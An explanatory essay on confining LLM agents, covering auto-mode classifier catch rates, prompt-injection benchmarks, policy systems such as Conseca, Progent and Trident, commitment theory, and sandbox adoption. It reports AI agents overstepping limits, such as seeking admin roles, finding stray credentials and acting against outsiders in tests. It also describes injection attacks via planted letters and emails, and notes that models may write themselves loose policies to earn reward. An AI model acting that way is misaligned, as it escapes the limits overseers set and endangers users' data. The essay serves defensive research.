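The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode caught about 83% of overreaching actions in a test of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The result is little evidence of the agent's own restraint, because the agent had already tried to overstep in every case. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

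In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own comments so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The agent's promises therefore don't affect the classifier's decisions, which seems reasonable.

Auto mode's catch rate depends heavily on the test. In the experiment where paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, auto mode caught 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions in that evaluation. This is partly because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review,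 but the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. Everyday requests are probably clearer than these tasks, though at least one real request, "cancel my job", was also ambiguous.

Prompt-injection tests measure how often an attacker can redirect the model. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, so repetition alone could explain the increase. Someone who can send Ana a hundred letters therefore has a much better chance of hijacking her sorter than someone who can send only one.

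Newer models resist attacks better. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. But those attacks were tuned to Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how the newer models would fare against attacks tuned to them. None of these results covers mistakes or overreach, which can happen without an attacker.

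The third figure, 24 out of 25, comes from the exercise in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a prompt that sent cloud credentials to an outsider. Claude received the same prompt 25 times, so the figure measures how reliably that prompt worked, not the share of harmful requests that Claude carries out. Claude didn't break its word, since the request came from its user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A model can therefore keep a promise to do only what its user asks and still give away the user's credentials.

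### How to word a limit

Since the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic has advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment that may be false, as it was in the July cases. A model given that sentence that then finds a working connection could conclude either that the sentence is wrong or that the internet it reached is simulated. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems were real.

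An instruction doesn't have this weakness, because a working connection is no evidence that the model may use it.

The same applies to the sorter if its developer writes "You can only read files in `Inbox`" and relies on Landlock to make that true. On a kernel without Landlock, a best-effort program would keep running and the sentence would be false. If the model then opened a file elsewhere, it might treat the success as permission. The instruction "Read only files in `Inbox`, and report any letter you can't file" is valid on every kernel and gives the model something to do when it gets stuck. Neither wording enforces the limit, so the developer needs the kernel's limit as well.

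### Writing the policy before reading the content

When code enforces a policy that a model wrote, the policy's strength depends on what the model had read by then. If the model writes the policy before it reads any outside content, nothing in that content can loosen the policy.

Suppose Ana has an assistant that can read files and send email. She asks it to go through her letters and email her accountant, Ben, a list of the bills.

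1. Before opening any letter, the harness gives a model Ana's request, her address book and the descriptions of the tools. The model returns this policy:

```
read_file    allow if the file is in /home/ana/Inbox
send_email   allow once, if the recipient is ben@accounts.example
otherwise    refuse
```

2. The harness stores the policy where none of the model's tools can change it.
3. The assistant reads the letters. One of them says that Ana must forward all her post to `eve@mail.example` to avoid a late fee.
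4. The model falls for this and proposes an email to Eve. The harness compares the recipient with the policy and refuses.
5. The model proposes the email to Ben, and the harness sends it.

If the harness had requested the policy after step 3, the model would have written it with Eve's letter in its message list and might have included her as a recipient.

The policy controls who receives the email but not what it contains. A fraudulent letter could still add a false bill, with the fraudster's bank details, to Ben's list. The address book also has to be trustworthy. If Ana's mail program automatically adds every sender to it, text from Eve can reach the model that writes the policy.

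Writing the policy early can also block legitimate actions. If a genuine letter asks Ana to confirm an appointment by email, the assistant can't do it, because the model wrote the policy before anyone knew about the appointment.

### IronCurtain

A user can also set the policy once, before any task begins. In IronCurtain, a research prototype by Niels Provos, the user writes a "constitution" in plain English, which the software translates into a security policy (Help Net Security, *IronCurtain*, 2026). According to IronCurtain's instructions, a model can help draft the constitution in a conversation, and a separate command then compiles it into fixed rules.

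Provos, in *IronCurtain*, gives an example for Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code. The constitution permits all local Git operations and requires human approval for the rest. The compiled policy looks like this:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| `git_status`, `git_log`, `git_diff`, `git_show`, `git_blame` | Allow |
| `git_add`, `git_commit`, `git_branch`, `git_checkout`, `git_merge` | Allow |
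| `git_push`, `git_pull`, `git_fetch`, `git_clone` | Ask the user |

A process outside the agent's sandbox applies these rules to every tool call. When it refuses a call, it returns the part of the constitution on which it based the refusal. Provos hopes this will steer a drifting model back to its task.

The user should read the compiled rules as well as the constitution. In ordinary Git, `checkout` can discard unsaved changes and `branch` can delete a line of work, and someone who wrote "all local operations" may not have been thinking of either. The IronCurtain project acknowledges on its site that people are bad at expressing exactly what they want and that the policy can't guarantee that nothing unintended will happen.

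### Policies for a single task

A single policy for all tasks has to permit anything that any task might need. Conseca, a Google system described in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), uses a model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool descriptions and information that the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses. For each tool, it writes a rule and a short reason that a person can check. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. When asked to answer urgent work emails, for example, the model permitted replies to addresses at `work.com` and forbade deleting any email.

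Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks, five times each:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, no changes to anything | 0 |

They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The test was small, with invented data and a single planted email. Conseca also does not resolve the case where the user wants the agent to act on what an email says, which Tsai and Bagdasarian list as a fundamental limitation.

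*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles that case by letting a model revise the policy as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes a wider policy.

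Before a new policy takes effect, a solver (a program that settles logical questions) compares it with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. A hostile email can therefore lead the model to propose a wider policy, but that policy won't take effect unless it is approved.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against office, banking and travel agents:

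| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it had read any hostile text. The approval rule did not contribute to the 1.0% result, since that configuration approved everything. The result shows that the model rarely proposed a harmful expansion in these tests. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a careful reviewer would have had few to read.

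*Trident* (2026), published in November, lets content influence the plan without letting it write the policy. In its main example, a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team account. Three models share the work:

- One writes the policy from the user's request and the administrator's rules, and never receives anything from the email. It permits one payment of at most $5,000 to the account of a vendor on file, leaving the account blank.
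- Another reads the email but has no permissions. It can answer set questions, such as which of three known vendors sent the invoice.
- The third plans the actions. It receives those answers but never the email's text.

Ordinary code then fills in the account number from the company's own records. New bank details in the email have no effect, because the payment rule doesn't accept account numbers from emails. The email could still cause an overpayment, up to the limit, or a payment to the wrong vendor.

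*Trident* also limits how much the email can steer the plan. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a choice among three vendors carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If an administrator allows a total of *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action, other things being equal, which is 1,024 for ten bits. A computer-checked proof establishes this bound, but the administrator's rules have to limit how bad each course of action can be.

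Under attack, agents using *Trident* completed 54% to 74% of the tasks whose steps depend on untrusted content, and the rate varied by model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that the policy didn't cover. The bit limits in the main runs were too high to have an effect, so this result reflects the policies and the separation of the models.

### When the model writes a loose policy

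All these systems depend on a model to decide what a task needs, and the model may be wrong. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that existing approaches usually leave the translation from plain language into policy to an "unvalidated LLM call", so nobody knows whether the policy is correct. The harness may therefore allow too much even if it enforces the policy perfectly.

There is good evidence that models misjudge which privileges they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

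Small errors in a rule can matter as much. To illustrate Conseca's format, Tsai and Bagdasarian give a rule that lets the agent delete any file whose path matches `/tmp/.*`. The pattern also matches `/tmp/../home/ana`, which points to Ana's folder, outside the temporary one. Unless the enforcing code resolves the path before checking it, the rule lets the agent delete Ana's files.

The best measurement of this problem comes from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces model-written rules in the Linux kernel. A model translated 607 instructions from real software projects into rules, such as one that stops the agent from committing code until the tests have passed. Every rule compiled within two attempts, but a sample of 38 rules written by another model detected only 77% of violations. Some were too narrow, and others were so broad that they blocked legitimate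 work. After that model saw the missed cases and revised its rules once, they detected 95%.

Policies that are too tight also cause problems. Conseca's agent sometimes got stuck because its policy didn't let it create an empty file. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under restrictions common in large companies, and the strictest set reduced their success rate by up to 18.3 percentage points. Blocked agents tended to carry on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. A model trained to finish tasks could therefore learn to write itself loose policies, because tight ones lower its reward.

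One remedy is for a person to review the policy. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules from tool descriptions, records of normal work and past attacks, and an administrator reviews the rules before anyone uses them. Reviewers can get tired, but they read one policy at the start instead of a hundred prompts along the way. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

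Some systems also set limits that the model can't change. ActPlane gives full force only to rules loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add rules later, but Zheng and colleagues treat those as help for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, not as protection against a hijacked one. In the worst case, the agent adds no useful rules and the earlier ones still apply. The systems by Zhang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues also have fixed rules that take precedence over the ones a model adjusts.

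A model can write the upper limit, if the limit is in place early enough. In a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, model-written rules that ActPlane loaded before the start prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour seen without them. They did not prevent the other 26%, which is a reason to have a person write the outermost limit. In Ana's sorter, the developer's kernel limits already serve as that outermost limit. A model could narrow them further for each letter, and if it chose badly, the sorter would at worst have access to the two folders and one server that the developer's limits allow.

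A harness can also let the model tighten its restrictions but not loosen them. A hostile letter can then at most persuade the model to give up something it needs, so that the task fails. Wang and Zheng argue that a harness should be able to tighten a sandbox while a program runs. But tightening doesn't fix a policy that was too loose from the start, unless the model happens to remove the right permission.

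### Limits that the model can ask to have lifted

An agent that can only tighten its own restrictions gets stuck whenever a task legitimately needs more access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that agents get additional access only with explicit authorisation. Many products accordingly let the model request an exemption, so how well the restriction holds depends on the judgement of whoever answers the request.

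A model that has changed course can try more than once. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous requests and the attempts were independent, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. Auto mode limits the number of tries. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

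Anthropic has also made some refusals final. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But a model still decides whether an action belongs in this category. Willison distrusts such protection because its decisions can vary, and prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He pointed out in March 2026 that auto mode let agents install a project's listed packages by default, so it would not stop an attacker who had tampered with one of those packages.

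An exemption does less damage if it covers little. In *Trident*, each approval applies to one exact call, and the user can inspect every argument before giving it. If a call breaks the administrator's rules, the system refuses it without consulting the user, so a tired user can't approve it. IronCurtain has an optional model that answers requests on the user's behalf, but only when the user has clearly asked for the action. "Push my changes to origin" is enough for the model to approve a push to that server, while "go ahead" is not.

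Withholding a credential from an agent is safer than issuing it with a restriction that the agent can lift. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out an agent's permissions when it receives a task and issuing only the credentials that the task requires. An agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its system, however capable or persuasive it is. This protection fails if the agent finds another credential by itself, as the PocketOS agent did.

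## Whether voluntary confinement is a meaningful commitment

Ana still has to decide how far to rely on the developer's voluntary statement that the sorter confines itself. Economists and philosophers have long studied the similar problem of how people who are free to change their minds can make promises that others have reason to believe.

### Giving up an option in advance

One way to make voluntary confinement a meaningful commitment is to give up the freedom to change one's mind. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The essay later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

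In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. Telling the seller that he won't go higher achieves little, because both know he would rather pay more than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller learns of the bet, her only options are to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

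The sorter's developer wants to reassure Ana rather than outmanoeuvre her, and two of Schelling's smaller examples are closer to the developer's situation. Some trucks carry a notice that the driver can't control the alarm and locks, and some bank vaults have a time lock, so threatening the driver or the bank clerk is pointless. Likewise, persuading the model to read Ana's private keys is pointless once the process can no longer open them.

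In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people bind themselves against their own later choices. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song and survive. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) gives Elster's definition, under which people commit themselves if they act now in a way that leaves them only some of the options they would otherwise have had later, and if binding themselves is easier than making the right choice unaided later. A call to `pledge` fits this definition closely, because afterward the process can perform only some of the operations it could have performed without the call.

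Verbeek thinks this definition leaves out commitments that make an action irrational without making it impossible. A man who decides on his way home not to stop at a bar has a reason to keep walking, even though he could still go in. A model's statement that it will read only files in `Inbox` is at best a commitment of this kind. That may be enough between people who hold each other to their decisions, but the model can still read every other file.

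### Five tests

Applied to software, these ideas suggest five questions about any promise of confinement:

1. Can the promiser undo it? If the buyer could cancel his bet, the seller would just wait for him to do so.
2. Does someone else enforce it? Ulysses depends on his crew, and the buyer on the person who took the bet. An enforcer may give way, though. Schelling points out that the seller could offer this person a small sum to release the buyer.
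3. Does it cover the harm in question? A union that has committed itself to a wage figure can still settle for fringe benefits, and such an "out" weakens the commitment.
4. Can others check it? Schelling calls binding oneself "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. A kernel limit protects Ana's keys even if she has never heard of it, but she can't rely on it without some way to check.
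5. Does it survive updates and restarts? In another version of the house example, the buyer acts for directors who have authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Their limit binds him until they meet. A process's limits last until it exits.

| | Pledged program | Optional sandbox in a coding agent | Model's stated promise | Company's undertaking to isolate its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
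| Can the promiser undo it? | Not while the process runs | Yes, by changing a setting or approving an exemption | Yes, with the next tool call | Yes, at some cost to its reputation |
| Does someone else enforce it? | The kernel | The kernel, for commands inside the sandbox | Nobody | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Does it cover the harm? | Only what the developer chose to give up | Often not the agent's other tools | Whatever the wording covers | Escapes during cybersecurity tests, with exceptions |
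| Can others check it? | Yes, with the source code and some skill | The user can, but outsiders can't | Only by watching what the model does | Only if the company lets them in |
| Does it survive updates and restarts? | Each start needs new calls, and an update can remove them | The setting usually persists, but an update can change its effect | It may fade within one session | Until the company revises it |

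The pledged program does best on the first two tests, and the model's promise does badly on nearly all the tests. The coding agent's sandbox is harder to place because products differ so much. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven agents. At one end, Mini-SWE-Agent limits only cost and the number of steps. At the other, Codex combines fixed rules, a reviewing model and an operating-system sandbox. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found that five of thirteen open-source agents rely on Docker containers for safety, and saw no sign of a common standard. A user who hears only that an agent "has a sandbox" therefore can't fill in the sandbox column of the table.

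### A company's undertaking

The last column describes what happened after the incidents of summer 2026. In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. They include the following:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection leads to the model's own API, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox. Testers verify all this before every evaluation.
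- When the model tries to break out before the evaluation, people supervise it closely, and it has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- During each run, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes beyond the stated scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

Customers who use released models with their safeguards on don't have to follow these practices. Anthropic says it follows them in its own tests.

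The testers have a reason to keep their promise, because Anthropic can presumably withhold its next model from a tester who breaks it. Nobody has similar power over Anthropic's own tests, so its promise about them rests mainly on its reputation. Schelling considered reputation a powerful means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but only if both the promise and the outcome become public. Anthropic's promise is public, but outsiders learn the outcomes only if Anthropic discloses them, as it did in July.

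The wording also allows internet access when an evaluation needs it, in which case Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. This exception is reasonable because some tests can't work offline, but the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders, were also of this kind. Protection in such tests depends on monitoring, and people can dismiss a monitor's warnings. Anthropic reports that reviewers in its training work sometimes treated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

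Part of the company's commitment is stronger than an ordinary promise. Once a run has started in a sandbox with no network connection, the limit holds whatever anyone intends, provided the sandbox has no flaw. The promise is to keep setting up such limits. The sorter's developer makes much the same promise. The kernel enforces each pledge the sorter makes, but only he can ensure that the next version makes one.

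### A malicious author can call pledge too

The best argument for voluntary confinement is that it is binding once in force. After the sorter's final call to `pledge`, the running process can't get its permissions back, even if a letter hijacks the model or the developer regrets his choice. Most human promises are weaker. A buyer who loses his nerve can still pay the $5,000 and take the house.

But the kernel enforces only what the author wrote. A thief could publish a sorter that makes exactly the same calls as the honest one and still steal from Ana in at least three ways:

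- He could use what the calls permit. With the `inet` promise, the program could send him a copy of every letter.
- He could act before the calls. While it was supposedly loading its settings, the program could read Ana's private keys into memory. It could then send them to him after confining itself.
- He could start another process before the calls. The limits don't apply to a copy that the program made earlier, so that copy would keep all of Ana's permissions.

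In each case, `top` would show the same promises for the main process as it does for the honest sorter. The calls are no evidence of the author's intentions, since a thief can make them as easily as anyone else. They matter only because they limit what the program can do. A program whose first line gave up access to files and the network and the ability to start other programs would be nearly harmless whoever wrote it, but it couldn't sort Ana's letters.

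An honest developer can also change his mind between versions. Suppose version 2 of the sorter can fetch web pages, and the developer removes the limits that would block this. The update installs itself overnight, and Ana doesn't notice because the letters still arrive in the right folders. She would find it just as hard to notice that an old Linux kernel lacked some of the restrictions.

Coding agents change especially fast. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of them in April and again in July 2026, and had to substantially revise three of their general observations. Those observations were about how the agents work in general, not only how safe they are, but a user who checked an agent's limits in spring still had good reason to check them again in summer.

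Voluntary confinement is therefore a real commitment about one process for as long as that process runs, but a much weaker one about the program's author, the parts of the program outside that process, and future versions.

### How many programs confine themselves

Users seldom come across voluntary confinement, partly because few programs use it. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, looked for it in the software packages of four open-source operating systems. Between April and August 2023 they downloaded nearly all the source code and searched it for calls to pledge, unveil, seccomp, Landlock and FreeBSD's Capsicum. They discarded calls that appeared only in comments or tests, and checked the remaining packages by hand. They also counted how many processes used these mechanisms right after a clean installation.

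| | Packages | Packages that call a mechanism directly | Processes that use one after start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 59,893 | 406 (0.68%) | 5 of 120 |
| Fedora 37 | 63,706 | 396 (0.62%) | 16 of 137 |
| OpenBSD 7.3 | 7,700 | 114 (1.48%) | 33 of 36 |
| FreeBSD 13.2 | 30,763 | 43 (0.14%) | 3 of 47 |

Overall, about 0.6% of the packages confined themselves. This figure overstates the variety, because 97 of the 406 self-confining packages on Debian were versions of Firefox. But the search concentrated on C and C++ code, and the package counts leave out the core programs that come with OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Far more packages, from 17% on Debian to 45% on FreeBSD, depend on another package that confines itself, but this is weak protection. For example, a terminal program falls into this group if one of its distant dependencies is a confined remote-login program.

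No package used Landlock to build a sandbox. The count is three years old, and Landlock has gained many features since, so the figure for Linux may have risen. *Threadbox* (2025), a paper on sandboxing, still cites the same study and puts the rate at around 1%.

Counting calls also doesn't measure how tight the limits are. On OpenBSD, the network tool arping calls unveil but grants itself the whole file system. It is still well confined because its pledge is narrow, but a similar program with a broad pledge would be counted the same way.

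Alhindi and Hallett inferred the reasons for low use from the code. A developer has to know every operation and file that a program needs, which is difficult for a large program, and sometimes has to split the program into separate processes. The amount of work depends on the mechanism. For example, gmid, a small server program, has 549 lines of code for seccomp, 96 for pledge and unveil, and 28 for Capsicum.

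Experience doesn't remove these difficulties. In *Playing in the Sandbox*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) watched seven developers who had used seccomp before. Each had an hour to confine a 115-line program that checks whether a server is reachable and writes the result to a log. Six produced a working filter, but no two chose the same system calls, and their lists ranged from 9 calls to 27.

Two of the developers allowed every call that the program had made in a trial run, including calls it needs only at startup, so an attacker who took over the program could have used it to start other programs. One of the two, who took longer than anyone else who finished, had pasted the record of the trial run into ChatGPT and asked for a filter. He noticed that the first version allowed everything by default and corrected it, but the new version stopped the program as soon as it had to rename a full log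 file, because the trial run had ended before that happened.

Only one developer also restricted the arguments of system calls. Others thought their filters were good enough, or didn't want to rewrite them whenever the program changed. None rearranged the program to open its files and connections first, which would have allowed much tighter limits. Alhindi and Hallett acknowledge that seven people can't represent all developers, but these seven had relevant experience, received about $250 each and knew that researchers were watching, so ordinary practice is unlikely to be better.

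For AI agents, the nearest figures concern users who add a sandbox, not developers who build one in. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 people who use coding agents:

| | Respondents | Main reasons or complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Use a sandbox now | 26 (38%) | Nine had no significant difficulties |
| Stopped using one | 7 (10%) | Six found the benefit not worth the effort |
| Never used one | 35 (51%) | 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the benefit not worth the effort |

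Current and former sandbox users most often complained about having to set everything up again inside the sandbox and getting network connections to work. Prasakis found respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university, and a third of them work in security, so sandbox use is probably less common among agent users overall. The survey may also undercount people who have some protection, because seven of those who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient.

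### Giving outsiders something to check

If the sorter is open source, anybody can read which calls it makes and what it does before making them. That would expose most of the thief's tricks, if somebody competent reads the code. The compression software xz was also open source, and an attacker still added a backdoor. Alhindi and Hallett note that OpenBSD confines xz by default while Linux restricts it less, and they argue that a sandbox would have limited such an attack. But limits on the `xz` command alone would not have helped, because the backdoor ran inside the server for remote logins. That server had loaded xz's library, and code in a library has the permissions of the process that loads it.

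Published source code also doesn't prove that the program Ana uses came from it. Remote attestation, which is hardware-backed proof of which software is running, can fill this gap. Suppose the sorter ran as a service on somebody else's computer, where Ana can't inspect the processes. With the kind of hardware that Abdollahi and colleagues use for Airlock, the check would go roughly like this:

1. Ana's computer sends the service a random number.
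2. Trusted firmware on the server has already computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of the virtual machine's initial state, including its kernel and start-up options. It puts the hash and the random number into a signed token.
3. Ana's computer verifies the signature and the number, which rules out an old token. It then compares the hash with the one published for a version that reviewers have read.

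If the hashes match, the service started with the software that the reviewers read, including its confinement code. An update that removed the limits would produce a different hash, so attestation would reveal it. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a related system, MICA, in which each virtual machine has a policy on how it may communicate with others. Nobody can change the policy after installation, and the attestation includes it, so an outsider can check both what the limit is and that it is permanent.

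Attestation is useful here because it lets Ana confirm the limits that will still apply after a hijacking. It doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that nobody has taken over the software since it started. For example, a letter that hijacks the sorter's model leaves the hash of the initial state unchanged.

Most users won't read source code or choose which hash to trust, but they could use a short declaration in a standard form. Alhindi and Hallett explain that Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, gives programs no access to system resources by default, so developers have to request what they need. Because these limits apply before the program's own code runs, a thief can't read the keys first and confine the program afterwards. Declarations also make versions easy to compare. Ana's computer could warn her that version 2 of the sorter requests permission to start other programs,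 which version 1 didn't. She would still have to judge whether the request was reasonable.

A distributor is better placed to judge that. It could reject LLM-backed programs that declare no limits, as well as updates that loosen them without a good reason. OpenBSD's figures suggest that such pressure can work. Its developers add pledge and unveil to the programs they maintain, and 33 of the 36 processes on a fresh system use at least one of them. Only 1.48% of the separately packaged programs do, although their developers could use the same simple functions. Part of the difference is probably that system services are easier to confine than large applications.

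Widespread use also makes exceptions easier to notice. An administrator of a fresh OpenBSD system could reasonably investigate the three processes that use neither mechanism. On Debian, where 115 of 120 processes used none, an unconfined document sorter would not stand out.
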